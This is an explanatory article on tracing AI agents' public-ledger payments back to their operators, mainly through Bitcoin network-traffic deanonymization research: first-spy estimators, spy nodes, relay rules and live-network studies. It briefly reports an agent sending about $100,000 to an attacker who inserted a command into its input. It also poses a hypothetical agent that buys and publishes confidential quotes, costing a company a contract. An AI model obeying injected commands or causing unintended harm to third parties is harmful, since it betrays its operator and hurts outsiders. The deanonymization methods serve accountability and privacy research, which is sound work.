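# Tracing AI agents on public ledgers through network traffic: what Bitcoin deanonymization research shows

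## What it means to trace an agent's payment to its operator

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some agents make payments on a public ledger, a shared record of transactions that anyone can read, such as the Bitcoin or Ethereum blockchain. Each entry contains the amount, the time and a string of characters that stands for the payer, but it does not identify the agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and controls its instructions and funds. Tracing a payment means working back from the entry to the operator. Network traffic offers one possible route. Since 2014, researchers studying Bitcoin and similar networks have found that an observer who listens to many of a network's computers can sometimes tell which machine sent a transaction first.

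### Addresses and signatures

Banks keep accounts under their customers' names, but a public ledger records funds under addresses. To create an address, a user's software generates two matching numbers, a private key and a public key, and derives the address from the public key. The software keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign payments. A signature is a piece of data that only the holder of the private key could have computed, and anyone can check it against the public key. The network rejects a payment whose signature fails this check.

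A valid signature proves only that the payer controlled the key. As Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy*, anyone who generates a key pair can start transacting without government approval or institutional sponsorship. One party can also hold as many addresses as it likes. An address is in effect a pseudonym, but a fragile one, because the ledger preserves every payment. Fanti and Viswanath (2017) warn in *Anonymity Properties of the Bitcoin P2P Network* that anyone who links a pseudonym to its human user may learn that user's entire transaction history.

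### How a payment spreads

The ledger's software runs on thousands of computers, called nodes, with no central office keeping the ledger. Each node passes transactions to its peers, the nodes it is connected to. When Fanti and Viswanath described Bitcoin in 2017, about 5,000 nodes accepted connections from unknown computers. Each could open up to eight connections of its own and hold up to 125 in total.

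Suppose Alice pays Bob in bitcoin. Her wallet, the software that holds her private key, writes a message containing her address, Bob's address and the amount, and signs it. *Deanonymizing Bitcoin Transactions via Network Traffic Analysis with Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes, message by message, how the transaction then spreads through the network. Alice's node announces to its peers that it has a new transaction, giving only a short identifier. A peer that has not yet seen the transaction asks for it, and Alice's node sends it in full. The peer checks it and announces it to its own peers, which do the same. Later a node gathers this transaction and others into a block, and once the rest of the network accepts the block, the payment is on the ledger.

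A transaction spreads through the network before it is added to the ledger, and the ledger does not record the path it took. To learn where it started, an observer must have been monitoring the network while it spread.

The observer can learn from IP addresses, the numbers that allow data to reach a particular internet connection. Each node sees its peers' addresses because the nodes communicate over the internet. Internet service providers assign these addresses to their customers. Fanti and Viswanath note that an IP address can sometimes lead to a person with the provider's help.

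### Agents that hold wallets

Not every AI agent that deals with a ledger can spend money. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of AI agents for blockchains by Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, sorts them by autonomy. Conversational agents answer questions about balances and prices, and typically only read the ledger. Instruction-following agents turn explicit commands into transactions, such as swapping one currency for another. Goal-directed agents receive an objective and plan their own transactions over many steps. *SoK* describes these as still largely experimental in 2025.

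Agents with spending power have already made payments their operators did not want. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that was supposed to tip someone $100 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker who had inserted a command into its input. The public knew which agent had paid in both cases. Marino and Juels worry more about an agent that acts under a pseudonym, because its victims may be unable to identify it or get it disabled, and may have no clear recourse.

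An AI agent has no legal standing of its own, so recourse against it would mean little. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026), the legal principal is still the human or institution that delegated the work. Tracing an agent's payment therefore means looking for its operator.

In a hypothetical case, a consultancy deploys an agent to write weekly reports on freight prices and gives it a wallet holding $500. The agent finds a seller offering a file of haulage rates for $25, payable on a public ledger. It pays, downloads the file from a public file-sharing site, and posts its report on an open forum under a made-up name. The file contains one haulage company's confidential quotes. A rival reads them and undercuts the company, which loses a contract worth $40,000. Nobody at the consultancy intended this or has noticed it.

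The haulage company wants to know who runs the agent. It has the forum post and the seller's listing, which gives the payment address. It finds a $25 payment to that address on the ledger, made two hours before the report appeared.

### The chain of inference

To get from the post to the consultancy, the company needs four links to hold at once.

| Link | What has to be true | One way it can fail |
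|---|---|---|
| Harmful act to address | The agent that posted the quotes also made the $25 payment | Another customer bought the same file that afternoon |
| Transaction to first machine | The machine an observer names really did send the payment first | The observer has picked a node that merely passed it on |
| IP address to subscriber | A provider's records show who held the IP address at that moment | The provider has deleted the records, or many customers share the address |
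| Subscriber to operator | The subscriber deployed the agent and controlled it | The subscriber is a hosting company that rents out servers |

Linking an act to an address is often hard, even though the ledger is open to all. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studies agents listed in a registry on Ethereum and tries to match payments to the agents that received them. The payments were made through x402, a protocol agents use to pay for services on the web. Even with complete ledger data, a payment could be matched safely only where exactly one agent had declared the receiving wallet as its own. Ambiguous payments were discarded, and payments into a shared escrow account could not be linked to an agent. The haulage company faces the same kind of problem from the payer's side, with only a price and a time as evidence.

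Linking a transaction to a machine depends on what network traffic an observer recorded. The simplest method, the first-spy estimator, treats the first node that the observer saw announcing the transaction as its source. Even if that is correct, the node may belong to a company other than the agent's operator, because an agent can send its signed payment to a facilitator or an RPC provider, which submits transactions for others.

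The signature on the payment does not identify the operator. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, distinguishes authentication from attribution. A system can confirm that the right key signed without establishing which principal is responsible. The company also has to gather its evidence from several parties, none of which has all of it.

Doubt accumulates along such a chain. Say the company is certain about the paying address, so that three links remain, and say each of them holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is

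0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 0.51, little better than a coin toss, although each step taken alone looks fairly safe. If the address is also only 80% certain, the figure drops to about 0.41. One poor link does more damage than several middling ones: with the address certain again, but a probability of 0.3 that the observer has named the right machine, the chain stands at 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or roughly 0.19. These numbers are illustrations and measure nothing.

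Assuming that the links are independent is convenient but probably wrong. Without that assumption, the probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link, times that of the second given that the first holds, times that of the third given that both hold. If each link has a probability of 0.8 on its own, the result can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. It is 0.4 if no two links ever fail together, because the three failure probabilities of 0.2 then add up to 0.6, and 0.8 if all three always fail together. It seems likely that links sometimes fail together. An operator careful enough to hide the sending machine may well have rented the server under a false name too, while a careless one hides neither, so an average over both kinds of operator would not be accurate for either.

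### Reading the ledger and listening to the network

Most cryptocurrency tracing uses the ledger's contents to find addresses that seem to belong to one party. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research joining the two fields, lists the usual clues: amounts, frequency, payment habits, reuse of addresses and timing. An analyst working for the haulage company might notice that the paying address buys a data file every Friday and receives its money each time from the same second address, and might conclude that one party controls both. The analyst still wouldn't know who that party is, but could find out if one of the grouped addresses has dealt with a business that knows its customers, such as an exchange that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

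Tracing through network traffic uses different evidence, namely which nodes announced a transaction, to whom and when, to look for an IP address. It can work even on an address that has never paid before and that no analyst could group with others. But while the ledger will still be readable in ten years, traffic evidence is lost unless someone records it at the time. If the company wasn't recording when the agent paid its $25, it can only hope that someone else was, or wait for the same address to pay again. The two methods can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues, working on Bitcoin nodes, used groupings of addresses from the ledger to correct guesses they had made from traffic.

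### What exists on agents

About half a dozen searches of the preprint literature turned up no study that applies network tracing to AI agents paying on a public ledger, though they could have missed work published only elsewhere. For now, any claim about tracing agents this way is an inference from studies of people and nodes. *Time Tells All* (2025) concerns people who use wallets, and its traffic logs came only from the researchers' own devices. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024) located validators, the participants that propose and confirm Ethereum's blocks.

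Research on agents themselves has so far used other methods, including analysis of the ledger. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 10,000 agents that appeared in a registry within eight hours on 29 January 2026. They belonged to 394 owner wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51.4% of them. In *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a sample of 746 registered identities corresponded to 605 wallets. Neither count identifies a person, but both suggest that the wallet the haulage company has found may serve many agents.

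Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied agents' network traffic for another purpose in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. They observed the encrypted connection between users and AI agents, looking only at the size and timing of the data. Their classifier recognised which of 50 agents was in use with 86.7% accuracy, in a test where every recording came from one of the 50. This is good evidence that agents leave recognisable patterns in traffic. But the eavesdropper in this study monitors the connection from close to the user, already knows whose it is, and learns which agent that user has opened. The haulage company would need to start with the agent and find out whose connection it is using.

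*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work in aim. It claims to be the first to define "agent attribution", the task of finding the operator responsible for deploying an agent from something the agent did, as a distinct security problem. An authorised investigator plants distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the company hosting the AI model to search its logs from that moment for the same content and report the customer account. If the freight agent were still shopping for data, an investigator might trace it with a marked file. The method does not use the ledger, and it cannot identify an operator who runs the model on its own machines.

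How well findings about people's transactions apply to agents depends on where the agent's payment enters the network. Chocron and colleagues observe that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, since they act through many of the same accounts and networks. An ordinary Bitcoin transaction also doesn't show whether a person or a program made it, and nodes relay it the same way in either case. If the consultancy runs its own node and the agent pays through it, the Bitcoin results should apply fairly directly, and an agent that pays hundreds of times a day would give a listener far more data than a person who pays twice a month. If the agent passes its payments to another company's servers, a listener who traces them perfectly will identify that company rather than the consultancy.

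## How listening nodes guess where a transaction started

Suppose the consultancy in the freight-price case runs its own Bitcoin node and its agent pays through it. That node announces the payment first, but nothing in the announcement marks it as the origin. Franzoni and Daza explain in *Clover* (2021) that Bitcoin nodes announce their own transactions by the same rules as the ones they relay, to avoid revealing the origin. A listener therefore has to guess the origin from when different nodes announce the payment. Fanti and Viswanath calculated how often such a listener would identify the right node.

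### One machine with many connections

Fanti and Viswanath's observer is a single machine that connects to every reachable node, meaning every node that accepts connections from unknown computers. It records what each node announces and when, but relays nothing. It can also open several connections to the same node, each from a different combination of IP address and port number, and the node treats them as unrelated peers. Fanti and Viswanath use θ (theta) for the number of connections the observer holds to each node. They based the observer on real attacks, including one in which the attacker held as many as 50 connections to some nodes.

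Extra connections help because a node does not announce a transaction to all its peers at once. It waits a different length of time before notifying each one, so an observer posing as ten peers learns of the transaction after the shortest of the ten waits.

### Trickle and diffusion

The relay rule determines how long a node waits before forwarding a transaction and which peer it tells first. Until 2015 Bitcoin used a rule called trickle. Every 200 milliseconds a node picked one of its peers at random and sent it the transaction if that peer didn't already have it. Fanti and Viswanath say in *Deanonymization in the Bitcoin P2P Network*, the 2017 NIPS conference version of their work, that they analysed a simpler rule under the same name. In their version a node puts its peers in random order and sends the transaction to one peer per time step. They also left out a shortcut in the real rule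 that gave a node a one-in-four chance of forwarding a transaction immediately. Their results for trickle therefore apply to a rule similar but not identical to the one Bitcoin used.

In December 2015 the developers of Bitcoin Core, the network's main software, switched to diffusion, in which a node waits a separate random time before sending to each peer. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so short waits are common, long ones are rare, and the time already waited gives no clue to the time remaining. In *Replace global trickle node with random delays*, sipa (2015) wrote that the purpose was to prevent anyone from ever guessing when the next send would happen. Bitcoin nodes send faster over connections they opened than over those they accepted, though Fanti and Viswanath model every link with the same average delay.

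### Why even spreading reveals the centre

Trickle and diffusion both spread a transaction outward at about the same speed in every direction, and this similarity matters more than their differences. At any moment, the source is near the middle of the patch of nodes that hold the transaction. Random delays make the edge of the patch uneven, but they don't favour any direction, so the middle remains a good guess for the source.

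*Rumors in a Network* (Shah and Zaman, 2009) shows that the source of a rumour can be estimated from the links between the nodes that have heard it, even without knowing when each one heard it. The method scores each node by the number of orders in which a rumour starting there could have reached all the others. Suppose five nodes have heard a rumour, with B linked to A, C and D, and A also linked to E. A rumour starting at B could have reached the other four in 12 orders, since E must hear it after A. There are 8 possible orders starting from A, 3 each from C and D, and 2 from E. If all 28 orders are equally likely, B is the source with probability 12/28, or about 0.43, compared with about 0.07 for E, at the edge of the group.

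In simulations on artificial networks and on maps of real ones, including part of the internet and the US power grid, this method found the source exactly or came within a few steps of it. Finding a nearby node is of limited use for tracing a payment, though, because that node usually belongs to someone other than the sender.

### The first-spy estimator

An observer who has recorded when each node announced a transaction can use the much simpler first-spy estimator, which takes the first node to announce the transaction as its source. Fanti and Viswanath call this the first-timestamp estimator. It needs no map of the network and very little computation.

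To calculate how often it succeeds, they assume that the network is a regular tree: every node has the same number of peers, d, and the links never form a loop. Under diffusion the race then begins as follows. The source has just created the transaction and has θ links to the observer and d links to ordinary peers. Each link is equally likely to deliver next, so the source reports straight to the observer with probability θ/(θ + d). With eight peers and one observer connection, that is 1/9. Otherwise an ordinary peer gets the transaction first, and there are now two nodes that might report it. The source can still win, but it has a rival, and with every further delivery it has one more. Adding up the source's chances over all these stages, Fanti and Viswanath arrive at

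P(correct) = (θ/(d − 2)) · ln((d + θ − 2)/θ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For d = 8 and θ = 1 this gives (1/6) · ln 7, or about 0.32.

| Observer connections to each node (θ) | Published formula, d = 8 | Exact count of links, d = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The last column corrects a small overestimate in the published formula. When k nodes hold the transaction and none has reported it, kθ links lead to the observer and k(d − 2) + 2 links lead to nodes that still lack it. Leaving the "+ 2" out of the sum gives the published formula. The error is less than five percentage points in all three rows.

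The first few connections add the most: going from one to ten raises the probability of identifying the source by about 46 percentage points, while the next forty add only 16. The probability falls when each node has more peers, because more nodes can then relay the transaction to the observer before the source does. With one observer connection, the formula gives 0.19 for 16 peers and 0.05 for 100.

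Trickle hides the source about as well as diffusion does. For eight peers and one observer connection, Fanti and Viswanath's formula for trickle gives a probability of about 0.28 that the source is identified. This is a lower bound because the formula doesn't count cases where the source and another node report at the same instant.

### From the tree to the real network

No real network is a regular tree, but Bitcoin's looks like a tree around most nodes, because nodes choose their connections more or less at random and short loops are rare in a large random network. If every node opened all eight connections it is allowed, the average node would have 16 links to other reachable nodes. A 2015 measurement put the average closer to eight.

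Fanti and Viswanath checked their formula by simulating both relay rules on that 2015 snapshot. For diffusion, the first-spy estimator succeeded about as often as the formula predicts for d = 8. They attribute this to the race usually being decided close to the source, where the tree describes the network fairly well. The trickle formula fitted worse, mainly because the number of peers varies so much between nodes in the real network, and the most common number in the snapshot was two. Diffusion hid the source slightly better than trickle, and the advantage shrank as the observer added connections.

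*Deanonymization in the Bitcoin P2P Network* (2017) concludes that the two relay rules, trickle and diffusion, protect users about equally badly. In the NIPS reviews of the paper, one referee disputes the word "similar", pointing out that the success rates differ by around 0.1 in the simulation on regular trees, where diffusion does worse, and that the order is reversed on the real snapshot. The objection is fair, and it weakens the claim that the 2015 change from trickle to diffusion made no difference, but both rules still leave the source exposed to an observer with many connections.

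Bitcoin has since made those extra connections much less useful. In May 2018, *Bucketing INV delays (1 bucket) for incoming connections to hide tx time* (naumenkogs) proposed that a node use one shared timer for all incoming peers instead of drawing a separate delay for each. Incoming peers are those that open the connection themselves, and an observer can only choose to be a peer of this kind. With a shared timer, an observer with 50 connections receives the announcement 50 times at the same moment. *Test inter-bucket privacy leakage* (MarcoFalke, 2018) describes Bitcoin Core as having, by September of that year, one timer for all incoming peers and one for each outgoing peer. In October 2025, *Use network-dependent timers for inbound inv scheduling* (mzumsande) refined this by giving a node one timer for each type of network on which it accepts connections, such as the ordinary internet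 or an anonymity network.

In the discussion of the 2018 proposal, a developer with the username sdaftuar simulated its effect on random networks of 5,000 nodes, with 2,000 trials for each setting and an observer connected on every available timer. The first-spy estimator found the source 19% of the time when incoming peers shared one timer, 26% with two timers and 54% with eight. On networks of 1,000 nodes, the user naumenkogs got 13% with one timer and 63% with eight. These results and the table above indicate that the 0.78 and 0.94 describe Bitcoin as it was before 2018, and that an outside listener on today's network is closer to the θ = 1 row or below it.

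The shared timer also has a drawback. When correcting an earlier simulation, sdaftuar found that slower relaying helps the first-spy estimator. The source then has more time to announce the transaction to listening nodes before other nodes receive it.

### What a map of the network adds

The first-spy estimator uses only the identity of the first node to report. An observer that knows which nodes are connected can use every report. The best possible method of this kind is the maximum-likelihood estimator. It calculates, for each node, how probable the recorded times would be if the transaction had started there, then picks the node that makes them most probable.

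Under Fanti and Viswanath's version of trickle, the limit on this method follows from the source's first move. The source has θ + d links and picks one at random. If it picks an observer link, which happens with probability θ/(θ + d), the observer has caught it. If it picks an ordinary peer, then from the next step on the source and that peer both hold the transaction and both behave in the same way. No later report can tell them apart, and the observer has to toss a coin between them. The chance of success is therefore at most

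θ/(θ + d) + ½ · d/(θ + d) = 1 − d/(2(θ + d)).

For eight peers and one observer connection, this is 5/9, or about 0.56. It never drops below one half, however many peers each node has.

Fanti and Viswanath describe a method called ball centrality to show that an observer can get close to this limit. Suppose a node reports the transaction at time step 4. The transaction moves at most one link per step and needs one step to reach the observer, so it must have started within three links of that node. Each report limits the possible sources in this way, and the true source is among the nodes that fit every report. Given enough time, at most two nodes remain, the source and the first peer it sent the transaction to.

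Diffusion is harder to analyse because a delay can be arbitrarily short, so a report never completely rules out any candidate source. Fanti and Viswanath use a method for diffusion that ignores when the reports arrive. It counts how many nodes have reported in each branch leading away from a candidate, and accepts the candidate if every branch contains fewer than half of the reports. If five nodes have reported, no branch may contain more than two of them.

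*Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (Shah and Zaman, 2011) had already derived, for rumors, the minimum success rate that this method guarantees. It is 0.25 when every node has three peers, about 0.29 for eight, and approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307, as the number of peers grows. The first-spy estimator's success rate falls towards zero as peers are added. Giving every node more connections would therefore defeat that estimator, but not an observer who has a map of the network. The highest success rate possible against diffusion is still unknown, and 0.307 is only what this one method guarantees as the number of peers grows.

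The difference is modest at Bitcoin's size. The balance method outperforms the first-spy estimator only when nodes have about nine or more peers and the observer has a single connection to each node. Because the balance method ignores timing, extra connections do not raise the lower bound on its accuracy.

There are also reasons to doubt that a real observer could achieve the theoretical gains. Fanti and Viswanath assume that the observer learns the map of connections over time from the addresses that nodes exchange, but Franzoni and Daza note that the Bitcoin protocol deliberately obscures who is connected to whom. Ball centrality also depends on knowing when the transaction started, which a listener rarely knows. Bojja Venkatakrishnan, Fanti and Viswanath (2017), in *Dandelion*, treat the starting time as unknown because a transaction can take up to a minute to cross the network. A rough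 maximum-likelihood estimator that sdaftuar built for the 2018 discussion was right about 15 to 20% of the time with one connection per node, no better than the first-spy estimator with a shared timer. Better programming might improve that result, but so far the case for using map-based methods against diffusion is mostly theoretical.

### Spies among the nodes

A listener can also join the network. In this model, a fraction p of all nodes are spy nodes, which relay transactions like any other node but record which peer sent them each transaction and when. Ordinary nodes cannot identify the spies and sometimes choose them as peers, so spies are also at the other end of ordinary nodes' outgoing connections, which the shared timer does not cover.

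Here the first-spy estimator identifies the first honest node that passed the transaction to any spy as the source. Its success rate is at least p, because the source must send the transaction to some node first, and if spies are placed at random, that node is a spy with probability p. Under diffusion the rate is usually higher, because the source also sends the transaction to its other peers, which may include a spy. Naumenko, Maxwell and colleagues (2019), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Transaction Relay in Bitcoin*, simulated a network of 6,000 reachable and 54,000 unreachable nodes. The first-spy estimator was right 11% of the time when 5% of the reachable nodes were spies, 19% when 10% were spies, and 52% when 30% were spies.

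Spies among the unreachable nodes did better than this when they were a small share of those nodes and worse when they were a large share. Their success rate was 18% when they made up 5% of the unreachable nodes, and only 21% when they made up 60%. A small share of spies can probably connect to nearly every reachable node, so adding more helps little.

A single party can afford to run many spy nodes. Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues estimated in 2017 that renting a thousand hijacked computers would cost $200. In a network with about 5,500 honest nodes, those spies would make up about 15% of all nodes (p ≈ 0.15). In Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, *Friend or Foe?* (2025) attributes at least 1,582 nodes to a single entity.

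No relay rule can reduce the observer's success below p, even one that breaks the symmetry of diffusion by sending a transaction along a single path first. A designer can only hope to bring the observer's success down towards p.

### Recall, precision and false accusations

All the success rates so far measure recall, the share of transactions whose origin the observer identifies correctly. Recall doesn't show how many other transactions the observer has assigned to the same node, so Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues add a second measure, precision. They assume each honest node sends one transaction. A node's precision is zero if the observer got the origin of its transaction wrong. Otherwise, it is one divided by the number of transactions the observer assigned to that node. The precision of the whole method is the average over all nodes.

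In the following example with five nodes, the observer has assigned the transactions from A, B and C to A, the one from D to D, and the one from E to B.

| Node | Did the observer name it for its own transaction? | Transactions assigned to it | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
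| Average | | | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The observer was right about both A and D, but only A has plausible deniability. A can point out that it sent only one transaction, so at least two of the three accusations against it must be false, and nothing shows which one is true.

Two observers with the same recall can have very different precision. An observer who attributes every transaction to one randomly chosen node will be right about one transaction in n, where n is the number of honest nodes. An observer who assigns the transactions at random, one to each node, will also be right about one in n on average. With a thousand honest nodes, both have a recall of 0.001, but precision is 0.000001 for the first observer and 0.001 for the second. Precision can never exceed recall or fall below the square of recall. If a fraction p of nodes are spies, the first-spy estimator always achieves a recall of at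 least p and a precision of at least p².

Outside this literature, precision usually just means the share of accusations that are true, which is the figure that matters when accusing a single suspect. The first-spy estimator always produces exactly one accusation per transaction, so its precision in this sense equals its recall. At a recall of 0.32, an observer who processes 1,000 transactions names the right node about 320 times and a wrong one about 680 times. Each wrong accusation points to a real machine with a real subscriber. An observer could make fewer false accusations by naming no node in doubtful cases, but would then miss more of the true origins. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 70.2% and a precision of 79% for a trained classifier, but their observer intercepts every connection of one chosen node and thus already has a suspect.

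The one-in-three figure applies only to transactions that start at reachable nodes, because an observer that only connects to reachable nodes never receives announcements directly from unreachable ones. When a transaction starts at an unreachable node, the first-spy estimator always picks the wrong node. Naumenko and colleagues counted about nine unreachable nodes for every reachable one in 2019. If all nodes sent transactions equally often, only a tenth of transactions would start at reachable nodes, and the observer's recall over the whole network would drop from 0.32 to about 0.03. Spy nodes that accept connections avoid this limit because unreachable nodes may choose them as peers.

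An AI agent that pays from the same address many times might be easier to trace, though this is an inference from the model. Suppose that an agent makes ten payments through one reachable node, that the delays are independent each time, and that an observer with one connection to each node records them all. With a 0.32 chance of naming the true node for each payment, the observer names it at least twice with a probability of about 0.88. The source's eight peers are equally likely to be named by mistake, so the chance of naming any one of them is at most 0.68/8, or 8.5%, per payment. Over a long series of payments, the true node should stand out clearly. The haulage company has only a single $25 payment to go on, so it can't compare results across payments in this way.

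## What listening has recovered on live networks

In a simulation, the researcher knows which node sent each transaction and can count how often the observer was right. On a live network, an observer may record which node announced a payment first but have no way to check whether that node sent it. Researchers can test their guesses by sending their own transactions or by comparing the guesses with separate evidence, such as ledger addresses that seem to share an owner. Two of the early Bitcoin studies did neither, so their numbers are hard to interpret.

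### Early attempts on Bitcoin

In *An Analysis of Anonymity in Bitcoin Using P2P Network Traffic* (2014), Koshy, Koshy and McDaniel tried to match Bitcoin addresses with IP addresses using only relay traffic, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Their program, CoinSeer, connected to every node that advertised that it accepted connections. Between 24 July 2012 and 2 January 2013 it collected about 5.6 million transactions, listening to a median of 2,678 nodes at a time. The researchers set aside 1.5 million transactions that combined several sources of funds, because unrelated people can build such a transaction together. Further pruning left 3.9 million.

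More than nine in ten transactions spread normally, with many nodes announcing each one once. For these, Koshy and colleagues could only apply the first-spy estimator. The other transactions provided more evidence. Sometimes only one node ever announced a transaction, which can happen when the transaction is invalid and the node's peers refuse to pass it on. In other cases, one node announced the same transaction repeatedly. Under the relay rules of the time, only the sender or recipient of a payment would do that, so the repetition connected the node to the payment. One IP address sent CoinSeer the same transaction about once an hour for 52 days.

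To link Bitcoin addresses to IP addresses, the researchers counted each transaction as a vote for the IP address they had named as its source. If they had attributed eight of a Bitcoin address's ten payments to the same IP address, the pair scored 80%. They kept only pairs with at least five votes, or ten under a stricter setting, and tried different minimum scores. Depending on the thresholds, they matched between 252 and 1,162 Bitcoin addresses with a likely owner's IP address.

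Most of these matches came from the abnormal transactions. At the loosest setting, normal traffic supplied only 178 of the 1,162 matches, and only 19 of those scored above 90%. The researchers had started with 1.68 million possible pairs from normal traffic, but 99.4% of them had only one vote. They concluded either that most people used a new address for every payment or that naming the first relayer was "ineffective at best and invalid at worst". The haulage company's one $25 payment from an unfamiliar address would also produce a pair with only one vote.

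Even a high score doesn't prove a match is right. If a sender's payments always reach the observer first through the same faster node, that node gets every vote. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they had no independent record of who owned the addresses.

Juhász, Stéger and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identify Bitcoin Users*, used more listeners and a more elaborate statistical method. They ran modified Bitcoin software on 140 computers around the world from 14 October to 20 December 2013 and recorded about 4.2 million transactions. Their computers also accepted incoming connections, so some nodes behind firewalls connected to them. They treated a node as a possible source of a transaction if it announced the transaction to one of their computers within two seconds of the first announcement that computer received. They then used the ledger to group addresses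 that seemed to belong to one user, and combined the evidence from all of that user's transactions.

Combining evidence has a large effect in this model. Suppose 10,000 nodes are active, the observer is connected to half of them, and ten announce a payment within the two-second window. There is a one-half chance that the source is among the connected nodes, so each of the ten candidates gets a probability of 0.5/10 = 0.05. If the same user pays again, and one of those candidates is again among ten early nodes, its combined probability is

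1/(1 + 19²/9,999) ≈ 0.965.

Here 19 is the odds against the candidate after a single payment, and 9,999 is the odds against any given node before any evidence. The probability jumps because, under the model, an uninvolved node is very unlikely to turn up early twice. That is reasonable only if each payment provides independent evidence, a condition Juhász and colleagues state. A fast, well-connected node could be early for many people's payments, and the model would then assign it far too high a probability.

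The researchers accepted any match with a probability above 0.5. They matched 22,363 users to 1,797 IP addresses, with an average probability of 95.52%. But 20,680 of those users were matched to three addresses, leaving 1,683 for all the others. The researchers think the three addresses probably belonged to wallet services, which send transactions for their customers. Fast relay nodes might produce the same pattern, and the data wasn't enough to confirm which explanation was right.

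### A test with known senders

Biryukov, Khovratovich and Pustogarov (2014), in *Deanonymisation of Clients in Bitcoin P2P Network*, did have known senders to test against. They targeted nodes that accept no incoming connections, which other listeners miss. They estimated that these made up about 90% of the network's roughly 100,000 nodes. Many sit behind a home or office router, which lets several devices share one public IP address and blocks connections from outside.

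An observer can't connect to such a node, but the node opens eight connections to reachable ones. There were about 8,000 reachable nodes, so two users would rarely share even three of their eight, and the set could serve as a fingerprint. When a node joined the network, its peers passed its IP address to others, and an observer with many connections could use this to identify some of the eight. If several of them were later among the first ten nodes to announce a transaction, the observer could attribute the transaction to the node connected to them.

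The fingerprint lasts for one session, as long as the node keeps its connections. During that time, an observer can use it to link payments from addresses that have no visible relation on the ledger, and to distinguish two users behind the same router. The researchers estimated that attacking the whole network would cost less than €1,500 a month.

They tested it in May 2014 on Bitcoin's test network, which developers use for experiments and which then had only 230 to 250 reachable nodes. Acting as several users, they sent 424 transactions, and as the observer they added 50 connections to every reachable node. They linked 59.9% of the transactions to the right IP address, compared with 41% when they added 20 connections per node. The relay rule mattered a good deal. At least three of the sender's eight peers were among the first ten announcers for 99% of the transactions that the sender passed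 on immediately, but for only 70% of those it sent with random delays.

For ethical reasons, Biryukov and colleagues didn't try to identify real users, so their figures for the main network are estimates. They measured how many connections its nodes would accept and combined this with the timings from the test network. They estimate that an observer who requires three matching peers could trace 11% of the transactions that unreachable nodes send. Requiring only two raises the estimate to 35%, but then only about 55% of the nodes the method suggests would be the right ones. To reach 60% on the main network, an observer would have to take up so many connection slots that some users might be unable to connect properly.

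Juhász and colleagues compare their 95.52% favourably with a success rate of at most 34%, which they attribute to Biryukov and colleagues. The comparison is misleading because Biryukov and colleagues estimated the share of all transactions an observer could trace, whereas the 95.52% is the model's average confidence in the matches it accepted. That average can be high even if the model misses nearly all users.

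### Checking network guesses against the ledger

If listeners usually identify the right machine and analysts usually group addresses correctly, payments from one group of addresses should keep coming from the same IP address. Neudecker and Hartenstein tested this in *Could Network Information Facilitate Address Clustering in Bitcoin?* (2017).

The study's two monitoring nodes connected to every reachable node from July 2015 to November 2016, while the ledger gained 96.5 million transactions. A node was named as a transaction's source only if both monitors received word of the transaction from that node first, less than 100 milliseconds apart. A source was discarded if another node announced the transaction too soon for it to have travelled from the supposed source through that node, given the speed of light in optical fibre. About 10% of the transactions passed these checks, and 79,079 different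 IP addresses were named as sources.

Neudecker and Hartenstein then grouped Bitcoin addresses by several published rules. The basic rule assumes that one person controls all the addresses a transaction spends from. Other rules are meant to identify the address that receives the payer's change. For every group with at least two traced transactions, they tested whether its most frequent IP address appeared more often than expected by chance.

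Under the basic rule, 14,879 of 282,950 groups (5.3%) passed the test. Other rules gave between 5.0% and 8.3%. When the researchers assigned IP addresses to groups at random, about 1% of groups passed. The listening therefore detected a real signal, though chance could account for perhaps a fifth of the 5.3%. The researchers also found that between 6% and 20% of IP addresses with at least two traced transactions were tied unusually often to one group.

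Neudecker and Hartenstein concluded that network data would not easily help to group addresses for the vast majority of users, although it might expose a small number of them. The test also left out most of the ledger. Of the 88 million groups the basic rule produced, 65 million contained a single address, and fewer than 300,000 had enough traced transactions to examine. A consultancy whose agent paid once from a new address would have been left out.

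### Why the results differ

| Study | Data from | What the researchers could check against | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koshy and colleagues | July 2012 to January 2013 | Only the consistency of their own guesses | 252 to 1,162 addresses matched with an IP address |
| Juhász and colleagues | October to December 2013 | Only their model's probabilities | 22,363 users matched, 20,680 of them with three IP addresses |
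| Biryukov and colleagues | May 2014 | 424 transactions of their own on the test network | 59.9% traced; 11% estimated for the main network |
| Neudecker and Hartenstein | July 2015 to November 2016 | Groups of addresses from the ledger | 5.0% to 8.3% of testable groups tied to one IP address |

The thousand matched addresses and the 5% figure disagree less than they seem to, because the thousand came from millions of transactions. In normally relayed traffic, Koshy and colleagues kept about one in 9,400 possible pairs. Their work and that of Neudecker and Hartenstein both suggest that listening exposed a small minority of users.

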